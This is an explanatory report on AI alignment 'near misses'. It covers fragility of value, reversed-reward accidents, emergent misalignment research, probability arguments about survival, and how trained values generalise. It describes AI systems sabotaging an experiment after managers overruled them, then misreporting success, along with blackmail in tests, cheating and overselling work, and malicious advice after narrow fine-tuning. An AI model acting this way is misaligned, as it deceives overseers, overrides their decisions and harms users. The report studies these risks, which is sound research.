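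Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that chooses what people see online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the goal they give it includes only the first two. Total value rises at first, then levels off and falls, whichever two the goal includes. Good early results are therefore weak evidence that a goal is complete.

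One remedy in the model is for the AI to keep every missing feature constant, which would prevent this kind of damage, but it is hard to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down. Another is for people to keep revising the proxy. In the health example, they would let the AI work until longevity reached 5, and then stop it or add comfort to its goal. To guarantee that such revisions help, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the AI wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. The AI must also let people change its goal, which the guardian AI described earlier does not do.

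### Missing parts and small distortions

The theorem covers goals that leave out something people value. An AI that learns from a vast amount of human writing might instead include everything people value but give some of it slightly the wrong weight. In the health example, a small error in the weight does almost no harm. If the AI counts comfort at nine tenths of its true worth, it chooses a longevity of about 5.6 and a comfort of about 6.9, and people's total is 12.47 instead of 12.5. If it counts comfort at half its true worth, the total is back to 10. The result becomes disastrous only as the weight approaches zero. If the AI counts comfort at a tenth of its true worth and the floor is low enough, comfort falls to −240 and the total to −190.

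Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, makes a similar objection to Yudkowsky. Grace compares leaving boredom out of human values to leaving the nose out of a face. A person listing human values or a child drawing a face from memory might leave something out like this, but image generators that learn from many photographs almost never omit the nose. Grace expects AI to learn values with similar accuracy, and can't think of a slight error that would be catastrophic. A slightly different idea of justice doesn't seem catastrophic, nor does a little too much weight on satisfaction relative to joy. Grace makes an exception for an AI that only pretends to share its makers' values during training, because its real goal could be almost anything. If such an AI took over, the likely outcome would be a total unaligned victory rather than a near miss.

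Some small errors do have large effects, though. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that gets a large reward, M, for reaching its real goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The agent can also stay at a stepping stone on the way, which has no value in itself. Suppose a slightly mistaken reward function gives M/20 for each moment at the stepping stone. If each trip to the real goal took 1,000 moments, the agent would average only about M/1,000 per moment by making the trip, so it would get more reward by staying at the stepping stone forever. A person makes the same mistake if they value money slightly for its own sake and so never spend any.

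How much a small error in a goal matters therefore depends on how much it changes the best available plan. Weighting two good things slightly wrong may barely change the plan, but rewarding a means as if it were an end can replace the plan entirely. An AI that learns its values from people could easily make this second error, because people praise means such as saving, obedience and hard work as well as the ends they serve.

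### Are people near misses to one another?

People's values differ too, yet few of us think the future would be worthless if someone else's values shaped it. Grace argues that human values span a range rather than a single point. People would probably still disagree after long reflection, and even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. If an AI's values fell within that range, the result should be no worse on average than a future another person chose.

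The usual reply is that people's values seem similar only because nobody has had the power to pursue theirs to the extreme. Two goals can lead to the same choice in every ordinary situation and still differ on the best arrangement of a galaxy. Carlsmith discusses this reply at length and borrows an example from the blogger Scott Alexander. Under nearly all moral systems, charity is good and stealing from the poor is wrong. But taken to the extreme, utilitarianism might mean filling the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious morality might mean having everyone sing hymns forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

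Carlsmith objects that this reply applies to people as much as to machines. Some of his friends would be happy with endless repeated bliss, or with pleasant experiences that have no connection to reality, both futures that Yudkowsky considers nearly worthless. If every small difference in values is fatal under enough optimisation, then most people are like paperclip maximisers to one another. You would even be one to your earlier self after a book or a love affair had changed you slightly. Carlsmith rejects that conclusion and thinks many people would create far better futures than a paperclip maximiser would. He also notes that defenders of the argument need to explain much more about when and why optimising for two similar goals leads to very different results.

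The fragility of value is therefore a real possibility, but it does not hold in every case. It is most worrying when a single agent optimises very hard and nobody can correct that agent. An AI with the same mistaken values would do less harm if it had to bargain with others or if its goals were easy to satisfy.

### From worthless to terrible: SignFlip and MisconfiguredMinds

The futures in Yudkowsky's examples are mostly empty or dull. A near miss could be much worse, because an AI whose goal involves minds has a reason to create them. Brian Tomasik, who writes about preventing suffering, describes two such cases on his website, Reducing Suffering.

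In the first case, SignFlip, people tell an AI to maximise V, a function that perfectly describes human values by giving every possible future a score. Then a cosmic ray or a programming mistake puts a minus sign in front of V. The AI now looks for the future with the lowest score, which is the worst possible by human values, and fills every galaxy it can reach with torment. A more accurate V makes the result worse. If people had come to care about insects and V reflected this, the AI would torment insects too.

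Tomasik compares this to a slip in an email. In 2016, John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, received a fake security warning from hackers. A campaign aide asked about the warning replied that it was "a legitimate email". He later said he had meant to write "illegitimate". The hackers got into Podesta's account. Leaving out two letters did a great deal of harm that a reply of gibberish would have avoided.

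In the second case, MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures. The AI tries, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and the brains it builds are a little abnormal. Vast numbers of them suffer from depression, anxiety or other severe mental illnesses.

SignFlip is worse because the AI uses all its intelligence to cause suffering. In MisconfiguredMinds the suffering is a side effect, so the same resources would produce far less of it. But MisconfiguredMinds is more plausible, because it requires only a mistake about what makes a mind happy, and people often make such mistakes. SignFlip requires a perfect description of human values, which nobody knows how to write, followed by an error that reverses the description and leaves everything else intact. Engineers can guard against such errors with error-correcting memory, or by having independent teams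 specify the goal. Tomasik still considers MisconfiguredMinds oversimplified, and only "perhaps slightly more realistic".

No simple moral goal is safe both when it is reversed and when it isn't. If an AI cared only about creating happiness, reversing its goal would make it prevent happiness, which is much less bad than causing torment. But even without a reversal, it might fill the universe with misconfigured minds. An AI that cared only about preventing suffering would have no reason to create those minds, but reversing its goal would make it cause as much suffering as it could, which is the worst possible result.

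Good intentions already backfire like this on a small scale. Some Buddhists buy captive animals and release them as an act of mercy. This has created a trade in which hunters catch birds, wait for the buyers to free them, and catch them again. The trade would not exist if nobody cared about animals. Tomasik still presumes that human concern for animals prevents more suffering than it causes.

Tomasik also doubts that near misses are worse overall than unaligned AI. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might share enough human values to avoid creating the most extreme agony, whereas a paperclip maximiser might simulate creatures in unbearable pain if the simulations were useful. Many near-miss AIs might also misunderstand consciousness and so create far fewer conscious beings than a well-aligned AI would, and perhaps less suffering. But futures like SignFlip are so bad that they might outweigh these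 considerations even if they are very unlikely, and Tomasik has no firm opinion about whether they do.

### A reversed reward in 2019

Something like SignFlip has happened in a laboratory. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an accident at OpenAI, where researchers were training a language model to continue text in a style that people would rate highly. While tidying up their code, they introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so the model was trained to get low ratings. This alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of a penalty that kept the model's text close to natural language. With both signs reversed, the model was optimized for the worst ratings but still wrote fluently.

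The researchers had told the human raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text. The model soon wrote only such text, even when the opening it had to continue was innocent. The researchers were asleep and didn't notice until the training had finished. They later suggested giving raters a way to stop training, like the cord that Toyota workers can pull to stop the production line.

This accident shows that one programming mistake can make a system pursue what people like least, instead of making it useless. The raters' instructions about what to avoid in effect described what the model was trained to produce. But the model could only write text, and anyone who read its output could see the problem. A similar error could cause a catastrophe only if it stayed hidden or occurred after the AI had become too powerful to stop.

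### Emergent misalignment

Language models can also turn malicious without a reversed sign. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a narrow set of examples. When asked about unrelated subjects, the fine-tuned model sometimes told users to electrocute themselves, recommended violence to make quick money, or argued for wiping out humanity. This effect is called emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on secure code did not cause it.

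The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because the answers were interesting, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions they had chosen in advance.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects had the same effect as training them on bad code. When asked for ten ways to make money fast, the model trained on wrong car advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than cartoonishly wrong advice.

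The effect also appeared when a model received no examples to copy, only a score that rewarded wrong answers. Such a score carries very little information, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the training drew on something already in the model. They found patterns of activity in GPT-4o that correspond to unpleasant characters, including one they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the ordinary model malicious, and weakening it made the malicious models behave better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar patterns in four other models. A search for their origin in a million web documents turned up recurring stories about villains and domination.

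These results matter for near misses because the narrow training moved the models towards a familiar human picture of evil, rather than making them worse in some random way. A system that learns what people value from human writing also learns what violating those values looks like, and a fairly small change in training can lead it to violate them.

Researchers disagree about how far the change reaches. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model takes on an evil character. They found that its answers become less evil as the questions become less similar to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between a question's distance from the training data and how evil the answer was came to −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The same training content also had a much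 stronger effect when written as requests for advice than as code. If Li and colleagues are right, much of the model's good behaviour survives the bad training, whereas a change of character could affect everything it does.

The effect is also far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-source models. Both were very large, and larger models were generally more susceptible, which is a bad sign for future systems. But the models usually learned their task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven affected training runs, stopping early avoided the misalignment entirely and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment afterwards with about 200 good examples.

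Some of these findings may depend on superficial details. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples also seemed to correct the models almost at once, but the effect depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data. A model's overall rate of misalignment is also a poor measure of how dangerous it is. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and hostility to humans, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate could behave badly in very different ways.

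These experiments don't show that an almost correct goal leads to a terrible one. The researchers deliberately gave the models bad examples, and a malicious answer to one question is not evidence of a lasting malicious aim. Results in more realistic conditions are also mixed. When Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. Domingues and colleagues cite other work in which cheating led to broader misalignment.

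### Keeping an AI's design away from the worst outcomes

*Separation from hyperexistential risk* (Yudkowsky, 2017) proposes a safeguard against cases like SignFlip. A hyperexistential risk is the risk of an outcome worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. The safeguard is to make an AI's design so different from any that would lead to such an outcome that no small error could turn one into the other. An AI that maximises V, the exact function for human values, breaks this rule because a single flipped sign would make it minimise V. Even without an error, it could be dangerous if it gave in to blackmail, because the most effective threat would be to create the future that V ranks lowest, and a blackmailer might carry it out.

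One idea is to add a decoy, W, to the intended goal, V, so that the AI's goal becomes U = V + W. W treats something harmless, such as a piece of paper with a particular meaningless code on it, as the worst event imaginable. If the sign of U flipped, the AI would fill the universe with such papers instead of torment. The article, on the alignment website Arbital, explains that this would not work because the AI would realise that the paper is likely to appear only because its own goal mentions it. The easiest way to prevent the paper would then be to leave W out of its successor's goal, which would remove the protection. The designers could instead choose an event that would sometimes happen anyway, but they would have to give it a small enough weight that the AI did not neglect everything else to prevent it. Even then, the decoy would not help if an error reversed V and left W alone.

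Yudkowsky prefers not to give an early AGI a full description of human values. It would instead carry out limited tasks and avoid any effects its operators had not approved. If it learned from examples, people would give death and everything worse than death the same label, so the AI could not learn which futures are the worst. An error could still make it kill everyone. Yudkowsky thinks that this danger is unavoidable in any AI powerful enough to save the world, but that futures worse than death are much harder to produce by accident, and that designers can try to stay far away from them.

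Readers of the article raised two objections. The first is that an AI that cannot tell death from something worse would have no preference if it had to choose between them, and would not help a patient in agony who begged to die. The second is that it is hard to see how an AI could learn what people value without learning what they hate, since finding out how much someone values being free of pain means comparing it with being in pain. This objection is especially hard to answer for language models, because they learn from human writing, which is full of cruelty. Designers could try to remove such material before training, but the AI would then know less about what it should protect people from.

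## How much probability near misses deserve

The probability of a near miss depends on how often failed attempts at alignment produce an AI with partly correct goals. If almost every failure produces an AI with no interest in people, near misses are rare. If many failures produce an AI that keeps people alive but gets something important wrong, near misses could be more common than full success. Nobody can measure how often each kind of failure would occur directly, so most of the arguments are indirect.

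### What survivors could infer

Both views appear in the comments under *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future*, a forum post that asks whether a future without extinction would be good or bad by default. One commenter expected a bad one, in which a single, narrowly misaligned AI is in control and causes large amounts of suffering. They thought alignment was finicky, with a "deep pit around the peak".

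A sceptic replied that alignment usually fails in one of two ways, and that no people remain in either case. In one, the AI pursues a stand-in for what people asked for, such as keeping its own reward signal switched on. The concept of a person is complicated to specify, and the stand-in isn't firmly tied to it, so people disappear once the AI optimises hard. In the other, training produces an inner optimiser with its own, probably completely alien, goals. The sceptic admitted that such goals might involve human concepts in some exotic cases, but saw no reason to expect the result to be bad rather than good.

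Both of these stories end in extinction, so they don't directly show what to expect if people survive. The sceptic's answer to that was Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once we have seen its effect. Let *a* be the chance that the AI in control is aligned, *m* = 1 − *a* the chance that it is misaligned, and *s* the chance that people survive if it is misaligned. The sceptic assumes that people always survive under an aligned AI. Then:

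P(misaligned given survival) = *ms* / (*ms* + *a*)

The top line is the chance that the AI is misaligned and people survive anyway. The bottom line is the total chance of survival. Suppose someone gives alignment a 30% chance and thinks that 5% of misaligned AIs would leave people alive:

(0.70 × 0.05) / (0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30) = 0.035 / 0.335 ≈ 10%

On these numbers, people who find themselves alive after the transition should be fairly confident that alignment worked. Now suppose someone else gives alignment only a 5% chance but thinks that 30% of misaligned AIs would leave people alive:

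(0.95 × 0.30) / (0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05) = 0.285 / 0.335 ≈ 85%

These survivors would probably be living under a misaligned AI, even though the overall chance of survival is 33.5% in both cases. Two people can therefore agree on the risk of extinction and still disagree sharply about what happens if it is avoided. Survivors are more likely than not to be living under a misaligned AI whenever *s* is greater than *a*/*m*, which is about 43% if alignment has a 30% chance, but only about 5% if alignment has a 5% chance.

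The sceptic's case therefore depends on alignment being reasonably likely, which the other side denied. They described full alignment as a tiny target surrounded by a large region of almost-alignment, where people stay alive but lose some important part of what they value. They asked why an AI that has learned enough to keep people alive should have a better than even chance of having learned nearly everything else. Another commenter added that in most futures ruled by ruthless competition, people would soon be eliminated because they would be a burden on whoever kept them. If people survived, some constraint in the AI's goals would probably be protecting them, and that constraint could be incomplete or broken.

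The formula gives the chance of a misaligned AI, not the chance of a near miss. Greenblatt's estimate that people avoid extinction in about 75% of takeovers rests mostly on AIs that care about people very slightly. If we use 75% for *s* and keep alignment at 30%, misaligned AI accounts for about 64% of the probability of survival. Most of that 64% would be total unaligned victories that leave some people alive. Near misses can also leave no survivors, for example if an AI replaces humanity with creatures it wrongly believes are happier. To estimate the chance of a near miss, we need to know what kinds of mistakes an AI is likely to make about human values.

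### Do values come as a package?

*Milton Friedman teaspoon joke*, a forum discussion, states the narrow view most bluntly. The writer argues that aligned minds are a tiny fraction of all possible minds, so partial alignment would be like shooting at an almost impossibly small target and only grazing it. The writer finds this weird to imagine.

Training probably doesn't pick minds at random, so near misses deserve more probability than they would if it did. A shot aimed at a small target will often land close by if it misses, while a blindfolded shot will almost never graze it. There is also more room around a small target than inside it, so near misses may be more likely than hits.

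An invented example shows how much the answer depends on the way errors occur. Suppose a good future requires an AI to get 20 separate values right. It has a 90% chance of getting each one right, and an error in one makes errors in the others no more likely. The chance that it gets all 20 right is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The chance that it gets exactly one or two wrong is:

(20 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹) + (190 × 0.1² × 0.9¹⁸) ≈ 27% + 29% = 56%

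There are 20 ways to choose one value out of 20, and 190 ways to choose two. Near misses are more than four times as likely as full success, even though the AI is good at learning each value. If people survive whenever the AI gets one particular value right, such as the value of human life, learning that they survived raises the chance of full success only from 12% to 13.5%.

Now suppose that the AI has a 90% chance of learning everything people care about and a 10% chance of learning none of it. Each value still has a 90% chance of being right, but there are no near misses, and survivors can be sure that alignment worked. The two sides of the forum exchange could therefore agree on how well an AI learns any single value and disagree only on whether an AI that gets one value wrong tends to get the others wrong too.

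Worley (2019), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, takes a position close to this all-or-nothing model. Worley says most outcomes cluster around total success and existential catastrophe, with little room for anything mildly good, mildly bad or neutral. Worley therefore concludes that it is better for researchers to reject a method that would have worked than to trust one that will fail, because trusting a bad method could do astronomical harm, while rejecting a good one mainly causes delay.

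The paper takes the clustering from Bostrom's work without deriving it. Even if it is correct, the clustering describes how good the outcomes are, and is only weak evidence of how close the AI's goals are to human values. Near misses could be common even if mediocre futures are rare. If small errors in a goal ruin the future, outcomes would form two clusters even if goals were spread evenly from alien to perfect, and most near misses would fall in the bad cluster.

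The *Milton Friedman teaspoon joke* discussion also contains a better argument for the narrow view. If a superintelligence were aligned on everything except how to share out wealth, people could perhaps ask it to align itself on that question too. A nearly aligned AI would then repair its remaining faults, and near misses would turn into successes. This would work for many faults, but not for a fault in the AI's willingness to accept correction. The AI guardian that confines people for their safety would treat a request to value freedom as a danger. Near misses that last are therefore likely to involve either a mistake about who should have the final say or a mistake that people do not notice while they can still correct it.

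### The information needed to build a hell

According to a different argument, the very worst near misses are extremely unlikely. Suppose aligning an AI means writing human preferences into it one bit at a time, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Specifying a perfect world might take many thousands of bits. Specifying a hell should take about as many, because it is the same request with the sign reversed. Anyone with tools good enough to build a hell could therefore almost certainly build a utopia instead. With worse tools, developers would in effect be picking preferences at random, and the resulting AI would kill everyone quickly and painlessly. A suffering maximiser could therefore come about by accident only within a very narrow range of technical ability.

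The range looks so narrow because each missing bit halves the chance of succeeding by luck. If a request takes 10,000 bits and the tools can supply 9,990, guessing the last ten will succeed only once in 1,024 (2¹⁰) attempts on average. A slightly larger shortfall makes success by luck almost impossible.

But an AI with 9,990 of the 10,000 bits right is not obviously alien. It could be an AI whose values leave out boredom or freedom. The argument works much better against cases like SignFlip, which need a complete description of human values, than against an AI that is missing some of those values, because an incomplete description takes fewer bits.

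The person who made the argument acknowledged a related weakness, which is that it assumes anything short of precise alignment is fatal. Some researchers think rough alignment would be enough to stop an AI from killing everyone, and if they are right, the chance of a hell should not be negligible. Someone else replied that misalignment could also be hidden. An AI might care nothing for human values but act as if it did because that was useful at the time. This person thought such an AI could still cause a hell, and might even be more likely than usual to do so.

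Language models weaken the argument further. Later training does not have to supply all the thousands of bits needed to specify values, because it can draw on what the models have already learned from human writing. Good values therefore take less additional information to specify, but so do bad ones, as emergent misalignment suggests.

### Tomasik's curve

If near misses come from attempts at alignment that almost succeed, their probability should depend on how much alignment work people do. On the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik compares the relationship to the Laffer curve in economics, where a tax raises no revenue at a rate of 0% or 100% and the most somewhere in between. With no alignment work, nobody points AI towards human values and the result is something like a paperclip maximiser, so the risk of a near miss is close to zero. With perfect alignment work the risk is zero because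 the AI's values are right, so the risk peaks between these extremes.

The example with 20 values produces a curve of the same shape. In this table, better alignment work means a higher chance of getting each value right:

| Chance of getting each value right | All 20 right | One or two wrong | Three or more wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | Almost 100% |
| 75% | Under 1% | 9% | 91% |
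| 90% | 12% | 56% | 32% |
| 99% | 82% | 18% | Under 1% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 2% | Almost 0% |

The cut-off at two errors is arbitrary, and allowing more errors would move the peak towards the top of the table. The all-or-nothing model has no peak, because it has no near misses at any level of effort.

On the rising side of the curve, better alignment makes near misses more likely, but it can still be worthwhile. Going from 75% to 90% in the table adds about 47 percentage points of near misses, but it also adds about 12 points of full success and removes 59 points of outcomes further from human values. If we count those distant outcomes as worth nothing, the improvement is worth making unless a near miss is more than about a quarter (12/47) as bad as full success is good. Someone who expects most near misses to resemble the safe but confining guardian would probably accept that trade, while someone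 who expects them to resemble SignFlip would not.

Tomasik, who is mainly concerned with suffering, gives a rough calculation of how small a probability might matter. Suppose that by default the future will contain a millionth of the suffering that could be created, and that SignFlip would create the maximum. Then a chance of SignFlip above one in a million would outweigh everything that could be gained by preventing the default suffering. By this calculation, it would be better if no values opposed to suffering existed for an AI to reverse. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and does not accept the conclusion as it stands. But no argument or experiment described here could distinguish a chance of one in a million from one in a hundred thousand, so people who give enormous weight to extreme suffering can't dismiss these cases just by calling them improbable.

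The curve also covers only the risk from near misses, and leaves out other ways that both AIs with alien goals and AIs that obey people could cause suffering on a vast scale. Tomasik thinks someone worried about near misses could do more good by studying how to avoid them than by trying to raise or lower the total amount of alignment research.

### How far trained values spread

Present AI is clearly past the start of the curve, since developers train their models towards human values and the models learn much of what they are taught. To tell how far along it is, we need to know whether those values hold in situations the training did not cover.

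Some of the most encouraging results come from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop the company's models from misbehaving in fictional scenarios that gave them a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmail or sabotaging research. Training Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1%.

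A different kind of training did just as well with one twenty-eighth as much text. In its examples, an AI gave careful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma. None showed an AI resisting temptation itself. The model still behaved better when tempted, and it did better on a broader assessment than models trained on scenarios like the test. In other experiments, training on documents about Anthropic's constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Such improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts.

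Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI found a similar spread in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. Compared with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training, it did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and benefit to users and significantly worse on three, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points over all 53. When the added conversations were all about health, the model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on code.

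Other results suggest that the effect can be shallow. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), Korbak and colleagues trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs making good choices and another on the same number about AIs making bad ones. They then trained both models in mathematics, coding and general reasoning, but not in safety. The models differed in the expected direction on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, but the difference mostly vanished in realistic conversations and agentic tasks. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on bad choices behaved better.

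These results conflict less with Anthropic's than they seem to. The OpenAI documents described AIs choosing well or badly in fictional scenarios, whereas many of Anthropic's explained a whole character and the reasons behind it. Anthropic's later training also rewarded harmless behaviour, which reinforced what the model had learned earlier. Documents about good behaviour may have little effect unless later training gives the model practice in it.

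### Good values with unexpected companions

Training a model on one value can also unintentionally change its other values. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained separate copies of four open models on individual values. They then measured how each copy behaved when other values were at stake, using more than 11,000 scenarios in which two values conflicted.

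The side effects had a pattern, but it was hard to predict from the wording of the values. The similarity between two values' descriptions correlated at only 0.05 with how much training on one affected the other, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Comparing the models' internal activity as they applied the values predicted the effects much better, at 0.45, but still fell well short of 0.89, the highest correlation any such method could achieve. Liu and colleagues mention earlier work in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories, which a developer would not expect from the words "be empathetic" alone.

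The same alignment training can also produce different values in different models. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they were supposed to behave, then gave both identical alignment training. The models learned different general values from it. Developers who looked only at the alignment training could not have told which values each model had learned.

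These findings count against the all-or-nothing model. If alignment were a single package, a model that did well on one test would usually do well on the others. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on a large set of alignment tests and found an average correlation between tests of only about 0.11. That is more than chance would produce, so the tests have a little in common, though noise in the tests would also lower the figure. Bad values seem to spread unevenly too, since Li and colleagues were able to predict where emergent misalignment would appear using a model's internal activity before the harmful training began. Current models therefore look strong in some parts of alignment and weak in others, which is the pattern that would produce near misses.

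Some failures even look like small near misses. For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put models from six companies into simulated jobs and looked for ways they went wrong. In one scenario, managers had overruled an AI research assistant's objection to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to report on itself. In that role, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro often secretly sabotaged the experiment. In one run it replaced a crucial file with zeros, reported that everything had gone well, and admitted what it had done only when asked directly. Models from several other companies also interfered without permission, but nearly always told the team.

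Many people value the welfare of other minds, and these models acted on that value by overriding the people in charge. The researchers were looking for failures and adjusted their scenarios to find them, so the results don't show how often this would happen in real work. Gemini also wrote in many runs that it might be in a test. Still, an AI with alien goals would have had little reason to protect the other model.

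### Which side of the peak?

On this evidence, the AI of 2026 would fall somewhere on the hump of Tomasik's curve if people handed control to systems like these and could never take it back. The models have learned too much about human values to count as random minds, and their remaining errors are too varied to call them fully aligned. But the experiments can't show whether more alignment work would now raise or lower the risk of a near miss. The tests count bad acts in chosen situations, so a model could lack a value that no test covers. Cutting misbehaviour from 22% to 1% of test runs therefore doesn't mean that the share of values a model has right has risen from 78% to 99%.

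Training a model on situations like those in a test can improve its score more than its general behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues found that their early method reduced misbehaviour in scenarios similar to the training data but not on separate, broader measures. They also say that they cannot rule out that Claude would take harmful action in situations their tests miss, and that they experimented mainly on small and medium-sized models.

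Hidden misalignment is even harder to rule out. An AI with alien goals that only pretended to be good would belong at the start of the curve but appear near the end. This is one reason good behaviour today has only partly reassured people. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Dalrymple finds current models more aligned than he expected but still puts the existential risk from AI at 5% or more.

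If hidden misalignment is rare, near misses deserve a substantial share of the probability that AI takes control, because the sceptic in the forum exchange expected failures to be alien and most of the failures researchers can observe are not. But those failures are a poor guide if hidden misalignment is common, and total unaligned victory should then keep most of that probability.

### Can partial alignment improve itself?

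An almost aligned AI becomes a near miss only if it gains control before anyone corrects it. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book on AI extinction, argues that partial alignment could lead to fuller alignment instead. It points out that models trained to follow instructions in one narrow area, such as answering questions in English, also follow them in programming and in other languages. The models seem to have the idea of following an instruction already, so a little training is enough to bring it out.

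On this view, developers could start with an AI that reliably follows instructions on research projects that would take a person a year, rather than one they could safely give absolute power over the world. They would ask it to build a successor that is trustworthy on two-year projects, then ask the successor to do the same for harder work and other fields. No system would have to align one much cleverer than itself. An AI with nearly correct goals would then tend to lead to successors whose goals were closer to correct.

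Several readers objected that the plan is circular. Someone has to judge whether each new system is more trustworthy, and AI systems learn to satisfy the judge. In one early experiment, a simulated hand learned to look as if it was holding a ball because human graders couldn't tell the difference. An argument that a successor is safe could fool people in the same way. One reader also noted that Claude still cheats on hour-long programming tasks. The author replied that each system's work would be judged by a slightly weaker system that people already had reason to trust, so the plan depends on whether developers can make the first system trustworthy on tasks like those it practised.

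Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that they have done so yet. In his experience, AI systems oversell their work, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. An AI company employee who sometimes calls current systems "pretty aligned" responded on LessWrong, objecting to the piece's mood but not to any of its particular claims. The faults Greenblatt describes are mundane, and none suggests a wish to take over. But he sees them mostly on large, difficult tasks whose results are hard to check, and building a trustworthy successor is that kind of task.

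## The ways people could remain in control

People could stay in control of the future if AI never becomes very powerful, if they stop building it, or if they build it and nothing goes badly wrong. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, sorts these possibilities using an argument with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. People survive if either premise is false, and each could be false in two ways.

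The first premise fails if scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful (a "technical plateau") or if humanity bans the research that would make it so (a "cultural plateau"). The second fails if extremely powerful systems have goals that prevent them from destroying humanity ("alignment"), or if people can reliably detect and disable systems with the goal of destroying it ("oversight").

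Survival in this sense requires less than human victory. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, near-extinction and a loss of autonomy as destruction. They don't count a future where AI holds political control but leaves people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. In this report, that future would be a near miss or a total unaligned victory. They also use a long time frame of a few thousand years.

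### AI stops improving

The most radical argument for a technical plateau is that the idea of superintelligence makes no sense. Intelligence consists of many abilities, which may not add up to a single quantity that can keep rising. A more modest argument is that present methods will stop producing progress. Developers may not have enough human writing to train on, and planning may require a new kind of system. According to a June 2026 report in To Vima, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun has argued that systems based on large language models will never rival human intelligence, and has compared their intelligence to a cat's.

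The main reason to doubt that AI will plateau is its recent progress, together with the talent and money going into more of it. The plateau would also have to be low to keep people in control. Cappelen and colleagues point out that millions of AIs with roughly human abilities could be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and the weapons. A plateau that ended after thirty years would not be enough either.

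The evidence from 2026 makes this route look less likely. In the second quarter, a typical engineer at Anthropic produced eight times as much code per day as two years earlier, and AI wrote 80% of the company's code, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. More code does not necessarily mean more progress, but Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, also sees evidence that AI is speeding up the development of the next models. The institute said so in a letter to the prime minister, who read it to a parliamentary committee, as transcribed in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute called it highly uncertain how far this will go.

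If AI stops short of AGI, there is no AGI transition, so the probability of that case isn't counted in any of the three outcomes. If AI reaches AGI but never becomes powerful enough to threaten humanity, people probably stay in control.

### People stop building it

A ban could work however powerful AI might otherwise become, because nobody would have to align or supervise systems that were never built. Governments could also control the specialised chips that the largest models need, which are scarce and very hard to make. Cappelen and colleagues describe three ways a ban might come about. People might decide after long debate that AI is too dangerous, AI systems might persuade them to stop, or an accident might frighten them into a ban, as the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships.

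The main obstacle to a ban is competition. Each developer could gain enormously by continuing, while the risk falls on everyone, and its rivals can continue even if it stops. A ban also gets harder as people come to depend on AI. None of the accidents that Cappelen and colleagues mention has shaped a technology for anything close to a thousand years.

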